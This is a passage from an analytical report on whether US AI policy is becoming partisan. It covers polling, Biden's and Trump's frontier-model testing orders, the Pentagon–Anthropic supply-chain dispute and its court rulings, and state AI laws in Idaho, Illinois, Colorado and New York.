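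Annenberg stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues it asked about, and takes that as a sign that AI is less polarized. The May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) only partly supports this. The gap on lowering prescription drug costs was practically the same, at 66 points, while the gaps on the other six issues, including immigration, inflation and Venezuela, ranged from 74 to 79. In stronger evidence for Annenberg's reading, 22% of each party thought Harris would have handled AI about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

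The word "government" can affect survey answers as a president's name does, because people know who runs it. That is the simplest explanation of Pew's reversal, since control of the White House changed between the two surveys. It doesn't directly explain a similar shift in views of companies, whose leadership no election changed. Pew asked the same people about their confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and the share with little or none was 59% in both years. But that share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, widening the gap from 1 point to 12. This is sorting in Fiorina's sense, and perhaps it happened because people came to associate the companies with the administration.

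Three questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey asked whether respondents supported or opposed one proposal and gave arguments on both sides. This format helps separate views of the policy from views of the institution.

| Who would act | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by passing a bill to require safety tests | 72% | 72% |
| The White House, by an order creating a formal safety review | 64% | 66% |
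| Federal experts, continuing tests they already run with AI companies | 56% | 65% |

Support is lower in both parties when the question is about the executive branch instead of Congress, but it falls 16 points among Democrats and only 7 among Republicans. Trump had signed an order on June 2 asking developers to submit their models voluntarily, as the Star-Telegram notes, so the last two questions described things his administration was doing or considering. Democrats may have been reacting to him, much as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted to Democrats on climate change. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the questions also differed in other ways. For example, the one about the bill mentioned tests to stop "bad actors" from turning AI systems into weapons.

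When a poll question names a rival country, the answers partly reflect positions that the parties held before anyone asked about AI. In a question that named China and Russia, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. Respondents also learn from a mention of China that a rule may have a drawback, and those who care more about American military strength can reasonably give that drawback more weight.

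Answers can change again when the question names a president as well as a rival country. In May 2026, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026). That is nearly twice the share of Republicans in a Fox News poll that month who wanted to coordinate with other countries. The questions and samples differ too much to attribute the whole gap to Trump's name, but Republicans evidently don't object to every deal with a foreign government.

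### Beliefs about who wins and loses

Borwein et al. give a reason to expect larger gaps in future. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians about the winners and losers of AI, and analyzed the responses with latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar answers. A significant portion of respondents saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of complementing them. This view predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. It also divided voters along existing partisan lines, and the researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

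This divide concerns a different subject from the testing bill, which 72% of each party supported. Annenberg's figures on jobs show a similar divide. In its summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. In the spring, half of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. A debate over whether to slow layoffs or retrain workers would also resemble arguments the parties had about business and labor long before AI.

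The word "easily" is still a prediction. Beliefs that match party lines show who might be receptive to a campaign, but a survey can't show that the campaign would work. The study also covers two countries, each with its own party system, so its results may not apply equally to Republicans and Democrats.

### Polls from groups with a stake

Two groups that favor stronger AI safeguards produced much of the polling on AI testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 81% of its Republican respondents would let the federal government delay the release of an AI system until its risks had been addressed. But it asked them to suppose that national security experts had already determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. In a real dispute, people would argue about whether the experts were right. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing*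 (2026) reports that 71% in the same poll preferred mandatory testing to voluntary testing or none. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between required and voluntary review, and 62% of Republicans chose required review.

The AI Policy Institute's summary of its polling overstates bipartisan support for regulating AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible" and lists the widest gap as 11 points, on export controls. Yet when respondents chose between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. According to one chart's heading, every oversight measure tested had more than 65% support among Republicans, but the full results, which the institute also published, include 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for international ones.

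Sponsors also decide which alternatives people see. In the same survey, 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. The two results are consistent, since standards can be most people's first choice and a ban their second. Advocates could still give very different impressions of public opinion by quoting only one of them.

The general finding doesn't depend on these two groups, since Fox News, Annenberg and Politico all found that most Republicans or Trump voters wanted some government action. In 2024, America's New Majority Project also found that two-thirds of Republicans preferred limits, even though its summary warned that limits on American development might let China become the world leader in AI. The sponsored polls can't establish how large the majorities are.

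### How firmly people hold these views

Few voters considered AI a top priority. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4% named it as the first or second most important issue facing the country, half as many as named crime. In a spring Annenberg survey, a third of people were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Voters also had no party to defer to, since they trusted neither to handle AI adequately in an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

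Annenberg's repeated interviews offer a more direct test, because they show how closely each person's spring and summer answers to several questions were correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for nearby data centers. For comparison, it was 0.66 for people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as stable as reports of AI use, which makes it unlikely that people were answering at random.

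Answers that stayed stable over four quiet months could still change once party leaders disagree. On many of the questions, respondents were also given arguments for and against a proposal before they gave their opinion. Tappin and McKay's work suggests that party cues matter less to people who know about a policy. If so, these respondents were probably less open to such cues than most voters, who may first hear of an AI testing rule from a politician they already like or dislike.

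## Federal AI oversight under Biden and Trump

Voters who have heard of federal testing rules for AI probably first heard of them from a Democrat. Joe Biden signed an executive order on the subject on October 30, 2023. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. Sixteen months later, Trump signed his own order, in which he asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models. By then his administration was in court against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

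### What Biden's order required

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) covered many subjects, but section 4.2 mattered most to frontier developers. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", which roughly means a large general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security or public safety. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous.

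The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had already done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule therefore required disclosure more clearly than it required testing. Section 4.2 also gave the government no power to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

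Commerce could set its own definition of which models counted. In the meantime, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as one multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the last shows how the thresholds fit together:

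10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The smallest reportable cluster, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would therefore need almost twelve days to train a model that crossed the general threshold and about 17 minutes to train one that crossed the biological threshold. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions.

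### The repeal and a new name

The Republican platform called Biden's AI order dangerous and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Trump repealed it through an order he signed on January 20, 2025. Trump's order also canceled dozens of Biden's actions on unrelated subjects, so the repeal was surely motivated partly by a desire to undo whatever Biden had done. But the platform had singled out AI, which suggests that Republican leaders also objected to Biden's AI order in particular.

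The repeal ended the reporting requirement but not federal testing. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with regulation, but the center continued to test models with AI companies.

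This mostly changed the center's name, and the new name may have helped it survive. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, the Republican and Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill that would formally authorize the center and give it $100 million a year, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Trahan was thus willing to fund the center under the name a Republican administration had given it.

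### Trump's order of June 2026

In May, Trump abandoned a draft of the order that would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version allows up to 30 days. Transformer credits the order's revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. David Sacks, a Trump ally who favors faster AI development, had led attempts to stop it. The main fight over the order was therefore inside a Republican administration.

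*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework through which developers can let the government examine a covered model before they share it with other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure.

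| Item | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory reports | Voluntary | Substance |
| Models covered | Based on computing power used in training | Based on a classified test of cyber capability | Substance |
| What the government receives | Information and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Substance |
| Main dangers examined | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence, self-replication | Cyberattacks | Substance |
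| Lead agencies | Commerce, with NIST writing guidance | Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, with NIST consulted | Substance |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | No requirement | Substance |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order says it authorizes no licensing | Mostly label |
| Using AI to find flaws in government software | Pilot projects | A clearinghouse that also covers private infrastructure | Scale |
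| Stated aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "Innovation and security" | Partly label |

The changes don't all weaken oversight. Biden's order was broader and compulsory, but a company's report on its own tests can leave out anything the company didn't look for. Under Trump's order, government experts can examine the model themselves if the developer agrees. A capability test can also catch a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train. But developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross a computing threshold, and outsiders can debate where it should be set. Outsiders can't debate a classified threshold, and voters can hardly punish a president for weakening a standard they can't see.

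The Congressional Research Service describes the shift from "safety" to "security" as a move away from concerns such as aligning AI with human values and toward protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks. A model that copies itself without permission is dangerous even if no criminal or foreign government is involved. Under Biden's order, the government asked about that risk, while under Trump's it measures the risk only to the extent that it shows up as hacking ability.

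Analysts disagree about how far Trump departed from his earlier policy. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had favored deregulation. The Congressional Research Service thinks it broadly continues the federal approach of voluntary testing and partnerships with industry. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the order went further than Trump had gone before but not as far as Biden's reporting rule. The same Congressional Research Service report mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a more forceful step than anything in either order.

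Reactions among policy specialists didn't follow party lines either. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, objected that the order was a step toward licensing and that classifying the details was "egregious". Dave Kasten, whom Transformer also quotes, thought the 30-day window a reasonable compromise but worried about models that companies use internally before release. Anthropic had used its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for about a month before the government knew about it.

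Anthropic welcomed Trump's executive order on AI testing, three months after he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic calling the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI".

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The dispute began as a contract negotiation. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of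 Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A rule of "all lawful uses" would permit any of these that the law did not prohibit.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a product. Laws already bind commanders, who answer to elected officials, and nobody elected Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably find that alarming, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

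Both sides could claim to be defending human control. Anthropic wanted to keep lethal decisions away from a model it considered unreliable, and the Pentagon wanted public officials to control the model. The contract terms were a weak form of oversight because they depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A law passed by Congress would have answered the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and could have lasted beyond one contract.

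On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

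Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. But on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying they were "very close".

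### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The case before Lin in California concerned the designation under an older procurement statute, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The other case, filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a parallel exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

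On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond before penalizing it, and had exceeded its powers under the procurement statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo. The memo cited possible backdoors, but the government later backed away from that argument, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

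The appeals court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority also found no constitutional violation. The two rulings can coexist on the statutory questions because they concern different statutes, but they are much harder to reconcile on whether the government punished Anthropic for its opinions.

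Much of the disagreement is about trust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the Pentagon's view. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Distrust was the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic, and in her view it rested mainly on the company's public criticism. If distrust of a critic is a sufficient reason, a supplier that publicly argues for limits on AI risks losing government business, but otherwise the Pentagon may have to buy from a company it sincerely expects to be difficult in wartime.

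Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued the Pentagon's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a serious argument about procurement that doesn't depend on Anthropic being left-wing.

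On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

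The judges' votes only partly match the parties of the presidents who appointed them. Biden appointed Lin, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

### How each party responded

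The administration's attacks used ideological labels more than party names. Trump's post accused Anthropic of being radical, left-wing and woke without mentioning Democrats. It was still quite a clear party cue, because few Republican voters would need the word "Democrat" to understand whose side a "radical left" company is on. Hegseth attacked "effective altruism", a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supported much AI safety work, and promised a "more patriotic" replacement for Anthropic. According to a leaked memo described in Lin's ruling, Amodei told Anthropic employees that the Pentagon disfavored the company partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

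Democrats in Congress sought to put limits like Anthropic's two restrictions into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed planned a similar bill. The fact that all three are Democrats is weak evidence of a partisan split, because the opposition party usually does more to restrain the Pentagon than the president's party does. The defense bill also normally passes with votes from both parties, so attaching the limits to it would be a way to seek Republican support.

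The organizations that took sides in court were more varied. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, former service secretaries and several technology trade associations. Ball joined one too, although he opposed the June order as a step toward licensing. Both positions are consistent with distrust of government control of AI. The one outside brief supporting the Pentagon came from Thayer. The range of Anthropic's supporters suggests that the dispute was not simply between left and right, though many of them were defending free speech or limits on executive power and may have had no view on autonomous weapons.

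Voters didn't visibly divide further. The first round of the Annenberg survey described earlier began ten days before Trump's post, and the second began two weeks after he signed the June order. The partisan gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. The share of Republicans who thought so rose slightly, so the order doesn't seem to have persuaded them that the government had done enough. The simplest explanation is that most people heard little about either event. In 2025, Republicans and Democrats had held almost identical views on a treaty to ban autonomous weapons.

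Relations between Anthropic and the administration also improved for a while. By April, Amodei was discussing possible collaboration on Mythos with White House officials, and the NSA had reportedly begun using the model. Leaders have changed course too quickly for AI oversight to have become a fixed party position yet, though Trump's attack on AI safety warnings in September made that more likely.

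### Should advocates want a party to adopt the issue?

Advocates of stronger oversight disagree about whether to keep the issue nonpartisan. Some think they must, because once one party defines itself against AI safety, every rule is at risk each time that party wins. Others reply that most large policies become law through parties. An idea that both parties mildly like can stay at the bottom of both agendas, and that seems to be a risk for AI oversight, since few voters consider AI a top priority.

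Trump repealed Biden's order after 448 days, but this is limited evidence that AI oversight is partisan. An executive order is the easiest kind of policy to reverse, since a new president can do it alone, and Democrats couldn't have passed a testing law by themselves in 2023 because Republicans controlled the House. The repeal supports the narrower conclusion that a president's signature doesn't protect a rule the other party has promised to remove. A future president could also reverse Trump's June order and his December 2025 order against state AI laws.

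Laws that one party passes alone have a mixed record of lasting. The Affordable Care Act became law in 2010 without any Republican votes and survived a repeal attempt in 2017, when the Senate rejected the last version 51 to 49. The Inflation Reduction Act, the main climate law of the Biden years, also passed without Republican votes, but three years later Republicans ended or shortened many of its clean energy tax credits. A testing rule would probably be less secure than the health law. Millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance, whereas testing mainly helps by preventing certain disasters, and nobody can point to one that it prevented.

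A single party would also struggle to pass such a rule. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Democrats had exactly 60 when they passed the health law there. The climate law avoided this requirement through a budget procedure, but a rule about testing AI models would probably not qualify because it has little to do with the budget.

Bipartisan sponsorship doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law either. The Obernolte-Trahan draft had a sponsor from each party and would have required outside audits of frontier developers. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that House Democrats had signaled strong opposition because they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and that Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. Critics also objected to the draft's substance, especially its three-year preemption of some state laws. Anton Leicht, another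 commentator, favored taking the deal so that work on federal capacity could begin right away, rather than waiting for a Democratic Congress that might not pass anything better.

Suppose, for illustration, that a party-line law has a 50% chance of passing and would last four years, while a cross-party law has a 20% chance and would last twelve. The expected protection is 2 years from the party-line law and 2.4 years from the cross-party law. If the cross-party law's chance of passing were 15% instead, its expected protection would be 1.8 years, less than the party-line law's. Small disagreements about such probabilities could explain why well-informed advocates reach opposite conclusions. This calculation treats every year as equally important. Someone who expects the most dangerous models to arrive within a few years should give more weight to whichever law can pass first, even if it is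 likely to be repealed later.

Another risk of a party adopting oversight as its issue is that the other side's voters may become more skeptical, as Merkley and Stecula think happened on climate change. Democrats responded more coolly to the tests that Trump's administration was already running, which suggests that either party's voters could react this way.

Which party acts first may therefore matter. A Democratic president would have little reason to repeal a testing program just because a Republican created it, and might well make it compulsory. A rule from the party that is usually more skeptical of regulation should be safer from repeal than one from its opponents, much as Reagan's support helped protect the ozone treaty. The June order gave advocates such an opportunity, but Zak Kukoff, another commentator quoted in Transformer, doubted it would last. He suspected that this would be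 the last administration to include both supporters of AI safety and supporters of faster development.

The federal record gives supporters of an AI oversight law reason to keep party identity out of their arguments for it. Passing the law with one party's votes would still be worthwhile, because a law that might be repealed offers more protection than no law. Democrats could pass a testing requirement mostly with their own votes and still keep the agency name that Lutnick chose. Republicans could make the June framework mandatory without calling its critics left-wing or unpatriotic. Either approach would make it easier for the next president to leave the rule in place.

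## AI laws in state legislatures

States began passing AI laws several years before Biden signed his order. State legislators have therefore voted on specific AI rules far more often than members of Congress have. Some of these rules drew almost no opposition, while at least one split a legislature along party lines.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, try to explain the difference. Their 2026 article in the journal Policy & Internet combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of five laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four triggers that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

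- How legislators define the problem. Calling an algorithm a "black box" presents it as something new, while calling it racially biased connects it to an old argument.
- Which policy tool they choose. A rule that companies must tell people they are using AI asks less of a business than regular testing under a state agency.
- Who takes part. Both parties may listen to academics, but a hearing with insurers on one side and civil rights groups on the other gives legislators a familiar cue.
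- Which policy area the bill belongs to. Each area, such as insurance or criminal justice, has its own committees, lobbyists and habitual arguments, and an AI bill can inherit them.

AI touches so many subjects that advocates often have some choice about which policy area a bill falls under. A bill on facial recognition could be about policing, schools, privacy or AI in general. Jacobson and her coauthors call this choice "subsystem shopping", because political scientists call policy areas subsystems. An advocate who does it well places the bill in the area where the parties have fought least.

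### What officials said they wanted

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate below 2%. The legislators who answered were probably unusually interested in AI. The sample included roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, so chance could plausibly explain a gap between the parties of less than about 18 percentage points.

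| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6, D |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9, D |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29, D |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3, R |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5, D |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% | 12, D |
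| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33, D |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36, D |

Legislators of both parties worried about AI, but the parties disagreed about formal regulation and about its use by the police and the military. The partisan gap on autonomous weapons was wider among legislators than among voters, who were only 2 points apart in 2025 on a treaty to ban them. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and legislators were told that such weapons could put fewer service members in danger. If the contrast is real, it fits Fiorina's finding that politicians divide before the public does.

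The evidence from local officials is more encouraging, because the partisan gap in support for regulating AI halved in a year. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of Republicans who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, and the share of Democrats from 75% to 84%, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16.

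The overall rise in support was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' increases was not, and the two surveys sampled different people. At the least, the gap between these officials' parties didn't widen during a year of intense news about AI. On climate change, the gap had widened as the issue got more attention.

Democratic and Republican local officials also expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Republicans were less favorable to auditing hiring software for bias and to rules meant to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair. Hatz and colleagues found no significant party difference on stricter data privacy rules or on banning police use of facial recognition, though they could have missed a modest one because each official saw only five of the 15 proposals.

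### Five laws in three states

The table gives the final vote in each chamber. The Idaho figures come from LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019), the Illinois figures from LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021), and the Colorado figures from the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) and *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022).

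| Law | Main requirement | House | Senate | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of pretrial risk tools | 60–0 | 33–0 | In favor |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI analyzes a job applicant's video | 115–0 | 58–0 | In favor |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on the race of applicants whom AI alone screens | 112–5 | 43–11 | Mostly in favor in the House, with a small bloc opposed in each chamber |
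| Colorado, 2021 | Tests of insurers' data and algorithms for unfair discrimination | 41–23 | 19–13 | Opposed |
| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by police, schools and other agencies | 53–12 | 28–7 | Split |

Idaho's law concerns software that judges may consult before trial to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit more crimes. Greg Chaney, a Republican, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, introduced the bill, which KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* described as a measure against bias. Chaney writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that his original version would have required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it.

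That version met objections in committee. One representative denied that the tools considered race or nationality, and a witness for the state's criminal defense lawyers said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. Supporters began to talk about transparency instead, and legislators removed the requirement to prove freedom from bias. The remaining bill required the tools to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, with no exception for trade secrets, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*.

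The bill's supporters had different goals, as the senators behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution had. The ACLU of Idaho, in *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019), backed it out of concern about racial bias. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated it favorably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, because it gave the public more access to information. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft it. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and risk assessment software makes such releases easier. An ACLU witness's account of Idaho's trouble with algorithms in Medicaid interested some of the bill's earlier opponents and made it look like a bill about government use of AI in general.

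The first Illinois law required employers only to tell applicants that AI might analyze their video interviews, explain how it worked and get their consent. Two years later, legislators added a rule for employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview. These employers must report applicants' race and ethnicity so that the state can look for bias. A Republican representative defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", but some of his colleagues thought even reporting was too great a burden on small businesses.

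Both the problem and the tool had changed, so the Illinois votes can't show which change reduced Republican support. The amendment passed the House cybersecurity committee 12–0 but the Senate Judiciary Committee 6–3. One would expect this gap if the policy area matters, but the committees also had different members.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on light rules like the 2019 one was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted notice and consent requirements because they implied that using AI in hiring was acceptable and might prevent stricter rules. Democrats may have seen them as a first step. One Illinois Democrat worried that notice alone would help employers justify using systems that discriminated.

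Colorado's insurance law had all four triggers. It was about discrimination, it put a state commissioner in charge of private companies' testing, and it belonged to an area where the parties already disagreed about regulation. Those who opposed it or sought major changes included ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021). The commissioner can investigate insurers and use their documents in legal action, according to the legislature's summary. Republicans therefore had more to object to than Jacobson and her coauthors suggest when they describe the law as self-testing without enforcement, which makes the strength of Republican opposition less surprising.

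A year later, many Colorado Republicans supported a law that was stricter in several ways. It barred police from using facial recognition for ongoing surveillance without a warrant or similar justification, and from using a match as the only basis for probable cause. Schools could not sign most new contracts for the technology until July 2025. Agencies also had to give "meaningful human review" to any decision with serious consequences for a person. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) lists seven Republican senators voting for the final version and seven against, with no Democrats opposed.

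At the hearings, six academics spoke or submitted testimony, all in favor of the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. A representative of the police chiefs encouraged a pause on new purchases. The bill covered education as well as policing, which may have kept it from becoming another argument about crime.

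A simpler explanation for some of this pattern is whom each law restricts. The Idaho law and Colorado's facial recognition law restrict government, while the two laws that met more organized Republican resistance restrict private business. A Republican who distrusts both bureaucrats and business regulation could vote that way without hearing from any professors. Five laws are too few to separate this explanation from the four triggers. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often partisan disagreement kept a bill from passing.

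### A frontier law in New York

Unlike those five laws, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is about frontier models, and many Republicans voted for it. According to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, it passed the Senate 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22 in June 2025. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and at least 16 of the 47 Republicans in the Assembly must have voted for it.

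| | New York's RAISE Act | Idaho's pretrial risk law |
|---|---|---|
| Party in control | Democrats | Republicans |
| Whom it binds | Developers of frontier models | Those who build and use court software |
| Opposition on first passage | 1 senator, 22 Assembly members | No senators, 2 House members |
| Changes | Rewritten after passage | Narrowed before passage |
| In force | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2019 |

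The main fight over RAISE was among Democrats. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed, and she signed the bill in December 2025. The agreed changes required a second law. The Senate passed it in another 58–1 vote, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and Hochul signed it in March 2026.

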